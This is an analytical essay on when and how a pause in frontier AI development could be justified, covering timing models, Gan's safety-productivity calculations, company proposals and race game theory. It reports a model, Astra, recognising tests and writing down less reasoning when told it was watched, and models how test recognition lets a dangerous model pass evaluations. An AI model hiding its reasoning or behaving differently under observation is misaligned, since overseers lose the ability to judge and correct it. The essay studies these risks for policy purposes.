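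### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal perspective and reached a very different conclusion, that even very long delays can be right in theory if they lower existential risk. The argument depends on how long humanity could last. If it could survive for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its future, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of that length.

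That is only true if humanity is safe while it waits. A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, allows for other dangers in the meantime. The reasoning is the same as in Bostrom's rule, but the yearly chance of extinction, m, replaces the individual death rate, and a successful launch ends the danger. The threshold becomes

P = m/(m + s).

With m at 0.001 and s at 0.1, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes 39 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's basic model. Most of the disagreement about timing can therefore come from ethics, even among people who agree about how dangerous AI is.

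Binder noticed that safety research can increase the danger by making a reckless choice look acceptable. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, which means it would accept a launch risk of up to about 9%. It would not launch at a 15% risk, but it would if a new safety technique cut the risk to 5%, even though humanity as a whole should keep waiting.

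People can also care about future generations without giving them equal weight. An online critic of Bostrom's paper proposed a test in which people alive today give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the basic model with s at 0.1, this sacrifice lengthens the wait from nine years to about 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 7%. Near the best launch date for people alive today, waiting longer reduces their life expectancy very little, so even modest concern for the future justifies a much longer delay.

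### Growth against extinction

Economists have usually asked how much risk people should accept for higher incomes rather than for longer lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) studies when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. The Digital Speaker's *AI* describes an example in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After 40 years, incomes are about 50 times as high, and the chance that the catastrophe has happened is one in three.

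Whether that is a good bargain depends on how fast extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, which Jones used in a lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), each doubling of income is worth the same amount. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. After T years, one more year of AI adds g to welfare but risks losing everything with probability δ. People should stop when g = δ(v + gT), so that

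T = 1/δ − v/g.

If v is 6, the best choice is to stop after 40 years (T = 40) and accept the one-in-three chance of catastrophe. With the same growth rate and yearly risk, suppose extra income loses its value faster, so that each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. People should then stop after about four and a half years, when incomes are up by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

According to Bostrom's summary, Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths. A rich person may benefit far more from another healthy decade than from a second house.

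Jones's model leaves out what people might learn during a pause. In a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. He later found that his code had settled on local optima, meaning choices that beat only the nearby alternatives. In the corrected version, pausing is the better choice in some cases where it wasn't in his original.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious. They compare 30% annual economic growth under an AI takeover with 1.75% growth without one. With a 3% discount rate and what they regard as realistic risk aversion, society should accept the faster growth only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, it would have to be at least 196 years away to justify the faster growth. With logarithmic utility, the tolerable immediate risk is about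 45%.

The gap is so large because their preferred utility function caps welfare at a fixed level, however rich people become, and today's consumption already brings people close to that cap. The published thresholds match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. If it were only 50 times that level, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9%. So neither the 0.28% nor Bostrom's 97% is a measurement, but the qualitative point is sound: people who are already comfortable should not risk extinction merely to become richer.

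Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their main calculation leaves out any fall in death rates due to AI, which would favour development. They doubt that including it would reverse their conclusion, because they think misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human welfare, is far more likely to cause extinction than the other dangers that AI might remove. But that reply is about human extinction, so it doesn't address Bostrom's argument about the ordinary deaths of individuals, which are certain.

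### Paying for safety instead of waiting

More funding could shorten the delay if it made safety research more productive. In the basic timing model, doubling the rate of safety progress, s, from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the best wait from about nine years to about eight and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 11%. This would benefit both those who want superintelligence soon and those who want it to be safe.

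Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, bases one estimate on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If that value is $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. No programme is certain to remove the whole risk, so he runs simulations with a range of assumptions about how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it. He concludes that society is spending too little on AI safety, even if people care only about themselves.

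Growiec and Prettner reach the same conclusion with more extreme figures. Even with logarithmic utility, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction and still enjoy the 30% growth. For a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, it should give up at least 10%. These figures are the most society should give up for complete safety, but spending that much may not achieve it. If a tenth of the world's income went to research, there might be too few trained researchers or good ideas to use the money.

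### What the calculations leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects most strongly to Bostrom considering only people alive today, given how much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the far future. He calls Bostrom's explanation of this choice a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the advice while policymakers are still influenced by it. He argues that researchers are responsible for which question they answer first, especially if there may not be time to answer the other.

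Bostrom replied to similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He added that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on people who might exist in future ages, so his earlier papers were even further from how societies decide. Critics answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that valuing future people less is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critics' answer is strong, because the calculation with a 10% sacrifice shows how much a little concern for future people changes the result.

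Häggström also argues that people care about more than their own well-being. He expects that most would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young want their parents to live. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Growiec and Prettner add that individual death, unlike extinction, can leave children behind. Someone might reasonably accept a risky operation for herself but reject the same odds for everyone at once.

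Other critics think the models have too few outcomes. In the models, catastrophe always means death, but a small group that controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%. People may also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would matter. If people were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. He examines this as a separate scenario but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main results leave out a possible reason to wait.

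Häggström's last objection is that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Under the timing rule, people would have reason to disagree widely about when to launch. With a starting risk of 50% and s at 0.1, a gravely ill person with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch almost immediately, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should want to wait at least 25 years.

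## What would a pause have to achieve to be justified?

Even without knowing how productive safety research is, it is possible to say what a pause must do to be worth having. It should meet five conditions:

1. It starts before the danger it is supposed to prevent.
2. The time produces knowledge or protection that lasts.
3. It ends on an exit condition that outsiders can check.
4. It does not store up a worse jump for afterwards.
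5. Its gain exceeds its cost.

A slowdown has to meet the same conditions, because it also trades time for safety.

### Why each condition matters

A pause can't undo a catastrophe or recall a system that has already spread, so whoever triggers it has to act on a forecast. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote this in September, so on his estimate the danger could arrive as early as March 2027, and defences that take six months to build would be ready by then only if work started immediately.

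A pause can also start too early. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He says slowing down to work on aligning them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

One way to start a pause in time is to set a threshold based on expected capabilities. According to The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath*, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 10 that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI substantially speeds up AI development. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects, not on any model in use. This is the right kind of threshold, because a company that waited for the finished model would act only after the capability existed.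 But a threshold protects people only if reaching it requires the company to act.

A pause must also produce something that still works on later models. Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. NDTV Profit lists his four priorities for that time: operational improvements such as better monitoring and sandboxing (running AI in a sealed-off environment), alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), and testing. Better sandboxes would probably help contain the next model too. An alignment method is much less certain to carry over, and if it didn't, developers would need another pause after the next advance.

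Conditions for ending a pause are hard to get right. A fixed date is easy to check but has no connection to safety. Nobody can check a condition like "when the system is safe" until someone specifies what to measure, what result counts as a pass, who does the measuring and what happens after a failure. The pass mark must also be achievable, because requiring proof that nothing can go wrong would turn the pause into a ban.

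Current tests may not be good enough to show whether a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a test about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

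Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in one in ten of the test scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in the ones it does. If it recognises none of them, it has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 scenarios without misbehaving. If it recognises half, the chance is about 8%, and testers can reduce it to below 1% by running 100 scenarios. If it recognises 95%, the chance is 78%, and testers would need about a thousand scenarios to reduce it to below 1%.

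A pause should not make the restart more dangerous than the development it interrupted, which could happen if unused chips and methods built up in the meantime.

A pause should be compared with the next best measure, not with doing nothing. Suppose a year's pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and four months of compulsory testing would cut it to 8.5%. The other eight months of the pause would then lower the risk by only half a percentage point. They would also mean eight months of deaths that better AI might have prevented, along with lost services and a shrinking lead over competitors.

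### How much safety research a promise requires

Many plans for slowing AI promise to cap both the monthly hazard and the delay, because a rival might catch up during a longer delay. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. His example covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model.

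The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which would leave people about a 6% chance of getting through a single month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Getting down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, because log₂ 57 is about 5.8.
3. If a company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months (from unrounded figures).
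4. The regulator allows 12 months of delay on top of the 18 months of development, so 30 months are available.

If safety research is only a fraction *a* as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum becomes 17.2/*a* months. At half the assumed productivity, it is about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months available, so the regulator has to break one of the promises. No pause of any design can keep both promises if *a* is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

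Each halving of the ceiling adds 2.9 months to the minimum time. Gan's ceiling works out to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. With a ceiling of 1% each, an example figure he cites from the AI Futures Project, the minimum is about 19 months and the dividing line is about 0.64.

Even the 0.57 is generous, because a company that spends all its computing power on safety research has none left for development. Gan therefore works out a plan that a company could follow, called *learn, then replay*. The company does only safety research for 12 months, then develops its models along the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the development research that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

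This plan keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 69% of its assumed value. The chance of a catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the full assumed value, compared with 75% in Gan's standard case at full speed.

Under this plan, customers get no service until development ends in month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of AI services. The five-year loss is fairly small because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes after month 30. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The company could then serve customers with 39% of its computing power while it developed the later models, and the five-year loss would be only 4.1%. However, this second plan leaves an 8% risk even if research is as productive as Gan assumes.

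The ceiling protects people less than it seems to. Staying at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. *Learn, then replay* does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. A cap on the total hazard over the period would limit the danger more directly.

All of these inputs rest on judgment rather than measurement. Gan took five from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: 18 months of development at full speed, a 75% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, three leading companies, and a year before a rival catches up. To derive safety productivity from the drop between 75% and 40%, he treated the government's cap as a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research and calculated that each month of research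 would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Safety productivity, the most important number in the example, therefore depends on a guess about what regulation would achieve and on Gan's decision to represent the regulation as a pause.

Other people are much less worried. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, and the ceiling and safety productivity stayed the same, the minimum would be about six months of safety research instead of 17.

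Researchers could begin to measure safety productivity on a small scale by developing a safety method on one model, recording how much it reduces bad behaviour, and then testing how much of the improvement remains in a stronger model. The test on the stronger model matters because *learn, then replay* relies on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of that knowledge lost its value by the end of the range, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work.

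The amount of work finished during a pause is not enough to justify it. Anthropic says that delaying its next training run helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That work may be very useful, but the number doesn't show how much the hazard fell.

### Early pauses, late pauses and overhang

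In Gan's example, the hazard at full speed passes the ceiling after 13 months, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety work, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 15%. After month 16.7, such a pause no longer helps, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

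This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice to pause late, because Gan spreads the danger across development instead of putting it all at launch. Bostrom also expects stronger models to make safety research more productive. When Gan assumes that safety productivity triples over the period and that half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Waiting therefore lowers the risk by only three percentage points, which is a small gain given the chance of misjudging when to pause.

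An overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause, can make the pause safer or more dangerous. To isolate its effect, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. A company pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. It resumes with four times as much as it had before and at first works twice as fast, so it finishes only about five months later than it would have without the pause. It therefore spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels.

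If the pause comes at the start, waiting with a weak model adds about 0.03 to the total hazard, but the faster crossing removes about 0.20, so the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 70%. A late pause removes about as much hazard but adds more, because the model is far more dangerous during the wait. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts around month 13, and any later pause raises the risk.

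Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If it rose with the square of speed, the same early pause would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 78%, because the rushed steps after the restart would add more danger than the shorter exposure removed. An overhang may therefore be harmless if the main danger comes from living with powerful models, but not if it comes from building them too fast to check. People who want a pause because AI is moving too fast usually believe the main danger comes from building too fast, so they have the most reason to worry about an overhang.

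A regulator could reduce the problem by limiting the pace of development after the restart. Another approach is to stop resources from accumulating during the pause. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. The stock of training hardware would then stop growing, though researchers could still find better methods. Manufacturers would also need time to switch back.

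The main drawback of a ten-year pause is that it would be far too long if safety research turned out to be very productive, and it would be hard to end early when nobody had made training chips for years.

### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways to slow a leading AI company. Gan tested versions of each, and the table shows their effects on the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points.

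| Option | If safety research achieves nothing | Across ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving frontier models | Falls by 5 if early, rises if late | Falls by 21 to 68, if freed computing power goes to safety |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers (such as 70%) and published safety research (25%) | Rises by 5 | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| AI research may use only older models (such as nine months old) | Rises by 17 | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |
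| Cap on existential risk (such as 1% a month per company) | Development stalls | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |

Gan adjusted each rule to use up a year of delay, so the results don't describe the project's own settings. His version of the rule about older models, for example, has a lag of 21 months instead of nine.

The form of pause the AI Futures Project describes would do little to advance safety knowledge, because all computing power would go to customers. In Gan's model, safety knowledge then grows at half its usual rate. If the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research instead, safety knowledge grows at more than twice its usual rate. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety would guarantee some safety research, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and a company could label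 its capability research as safety research.

Restricting AI research to older models is the most direct way to slow recursive self-improvement. But in Gan's model, most of the resulting delay comes near the end, when the AI models in use are most dangerous. This helps if safety research is much more productive by then, but otherwise it may do harm.

The cap on risk has the best exit condition in principle, since a company could advance as soon as independent assessors judged the risk low enough, but the length of the delay is unpredictable. In Gan's version, the delay is 12 months at the assumed safety productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Assessors would also have to estimate existential risk to within a percentage point a month, which is hard when experts disagree widely about that risk.

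### Amodei's waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He instead wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI.

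Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trains a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, and it may lengthen the wait later.

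Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He imagines that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude reaches a critical level of capability after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. By Gan's figures, that would halve the hazard about once, even if the company spent the whole time and all its computing power on safety. Gan's example requires 5.8 halvings. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, or four to six halvings.

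The longer waiting period could therefore make a large difference, but only if companies used it for safety research. Anthropic's rule restricts only the newest model, so the company could spend the two weeks using the previous model to improve the next one.

A waiting period starts at a sensible time, before the new model has helped to build its successor, and is too short to create much of an overhang. It also disrupts the company little, because the company can still use the model for other things. Its weakness is that it may end before people have learned enough. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar one would fit into a 90-day waiting period but not a 14-day one.

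Amodei's September essay contains a better exit condition. Under a system of checkpoints, once a model reached a set level of capability, the company would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it. Embedded evaluators would verify compliance. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports outside audits but doubts that they will have any power to constrain companies. He also says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can't confirm that a company has met an exit condition without seeing the relevant evidence.

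Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check. Such checks matter most for the power to extend a waiting period. Congress could limit each extension and require the agency to publish its reasons.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reasoning is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and the limits could rise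 as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power, developers can track it over time, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress. But a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example when its developer gives it new tools or trains it to work as an agent. If perplexity were the only measure, a company's models could become more dangerous without reaching a threshold.

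The criterion for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Astra writes down less when someone is reading, which suggests that a strict standard might already rule out some current models.

In principle this proposal starts the pause in time, because developers would stop before each threshold, and it links the restart to safety. But OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be, so nobody can tell yet whether developers would stop early enough. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of how far AI may exceed human abilities before it faces restrictions, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. The lack of a common method affects Amodei's plan just as much.

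### Rules for restarting

Lawmakers have also neglected exit conditions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines forty laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explains when operation may resume. Perez is writing about systems already in use. When to resume is a harder question for a pause in development, because developers would need evidence about models they haven't built yet.

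On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a method of getting around the safeguards. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a filter that blocked this method, and restored access in stages until July 1. The restart was orderly, and it was quick because the problem was specific and the company could show that it had fixed it. When the reason for a pause is a general worry that progress is too fast, there is no specific fix that anyone can test.

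Voluntary delays are even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence if Anthropic let them see the schedule and publish their findings.

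To make a restart workable, a regulator could publish the tests and pass marks before the pause began and have independent evaluators apply them. Developers who passed could resume at a limited pace, with more tests before each increase in speed, which would also contain any overhang from the pause. The regulator could also set a date for the pause to end unless she renewed it and gave reasons. Without an end date, officials could keep putting off the restart, as Bostrom's swimmer puts off getting into cold water.

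## Would a pause work if rivals carried on?

A regulator can make developers in her own country pass tests before they restart, but she has no power over developers abroad. If they carry on, the country that stops gives up its lead, and the next dangerous system may come from somebody less careful. Donald Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason. In September he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. A company that stops while its competitors keep training faces the same problem.

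### When stopping is the losing choice

Suppose two equally advanced countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. Being ahead is worth 10, level 5 and behind 0. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both pause, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. The table shows A's average result, depending on how much it would lose in a catastrophe.

| Country A | Country B | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 50 | Catastrophe costs 120 |
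|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Pauses | 7 | 2.5 | −8 |
| Pauses | Races | −3 | −7.5 | −18 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −5 | −19 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 20, A does better by racing whatever B does, so game theorists call pausing a *dominated* choice. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 5 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people have in mind when they say that a pause can't survive competition.

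If the loss from a catastrophe is 50, A should pause if B pauses and race if B races. Neither country would want to break a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other to keep it. If the loss is 120, A should pause even if B races, because joining the race would gain it 5 and add 6 to its expected loss. In this example, A should race whatever B does only if the loss is below about 33, and should pause whatever B does if it is above 100.

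Suppose B is more careless and creates an 18% risk when it races alone, instead of 15%. A then removes only two percentage points of risk by staying out of the race, so it gains from pausing alone only if a catastrophe would mean a loss of more than 250. B's carelessness therefore gives A a good reason not to pause alone, but it also makes a joint pause more valuable.

### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

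Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out a fuller version of this game for superintelligence. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, and a country that pauses to make its system safe has none. A country that pauses can still win, but racing gives it better odds. The outcome depends on four quantities:

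- how far the frontrunner is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

Let p be a country's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^B. A country should match its rival's pause when

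C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1,

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal rivals, with σ at 0.1, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (the paper calls this "Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should pause if it trusts the other to pause ("Trust"). Above 8.9 times, each should pause regardless ("Safe Harmony").

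A clear lead makes restraint easier for the frontrunner and harder for the laggard. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning, it should pause once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it ("Subversion"), which is what critics of a one-sided pause fear.

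Countries could make a joint pause easier by agreeing to share the benefits of AI. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Greater uncertainty also helps, since doubling σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner, although they interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

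These thresholds are low if losing control could mean human extinction, which most people would consider far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that self-interest always requires racing. It doesn't show that a moratorium is likely, because governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024. At November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for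 a prohibition on superintelligence.

### How long a pause could hold

In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries choose only once, whereas real countries could pause and later change their minds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause could last. In his model, the follower is six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods (*diffusion*). Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy.

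This is why a country six months behind may need more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. If diffusion contributes u times as much to the follower's progress as its own research when the leader stops, then

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

Without diffusion, the ratio of pause length to lead is 1. With u at about 3.9, it is 2, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them, but he didn't measure diffusion itself.

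By the same simple formula, a leader that paused for 12 months would lose about 69% of its lead over the follower in the first six months.

The table shows Gan's results for the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if countries that pause continue their safety research. That chance depends heavily on whether the first country to build AI that surpasses top human experts can then end the danger from the other country's AI.

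| Policy | If the first to finish ends the danger | If both countries continue to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the more hopeful case, a joint 12-month pause leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. In the less hopeful case, pausing alone achieves very little, because the follower still goes through the dangerous stages with weaker safety research.

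A slowdown in one country can raise the total risk. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling that applies only to the leader raises the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader just before the end, so the follower catches up when both sides' systems are most dangerous.

### Why monitoring gets harder

A joint pause is stable only if neither country gains by secretly continuing. Gan gives each country 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances. If a cheat is caught in time, the other country restarts and both end up in an open race. With a chance q of being caught in time, cheating is worth

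3.2 − 2.2q,

which is less than 2.5 when q is above about 32%. Deterrence therefore doesn't require inspectors to catch every cheat.

But inspectors have to catch the follower before it overtakes the frozen frontier, and they have less time to do this as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so the longer the follower waits before cheating, the faster its secret programme can run. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after a year of honest compliance, and 5.7 after two years, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Finding violations faster costs more. Once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating.

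| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the period the model covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
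| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the exact months mean little. The reason for the deadline, that the follower can catch up faster as its research capacity grows, is more robust. If that capacity stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, so an agreement that covered the production of training chips as well as their use could last longer.

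Agreement may be harder than it looks in the example. At a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for, even at the start.

The example also works only if the threat to restart is believable, and it may not be if racing is very dangerous. When Gan uses his model's own 80% risk for a race, the leader would rather let its rival advance than join in. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that fears catastrophe enough wouldn't want to cheat, but this helps only if both countries are equally afraid.

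However, Gan may exaggerate how much a follower would gain by cheating. He counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause still loses the race to the finish, because the leader has more computing power when it restarts. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a war.

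### What inspectors would have to see

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, with a pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, companies would train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny. The agreement in Gan's main example can hold for less than 19 months, so Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on computing power.

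Data centres are the easiest part of AI development to see from outside. One that can train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But photographs don't show what the chips are doing, and the same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety research.

Chips are small and easy to move, but only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could detect smuggling by comparing production records with the chips they find. But a country can also use chips abroad, which an agreement that counted only the chips inside each country would miss. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should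 involve humans, Bessent says*.

To verify that nobody is training a forbidden model, inspectors would need access to data centres or to records that operators can't falsify. An operator trying to cheat could split the training among several sites or disguise it as routine work for customers.

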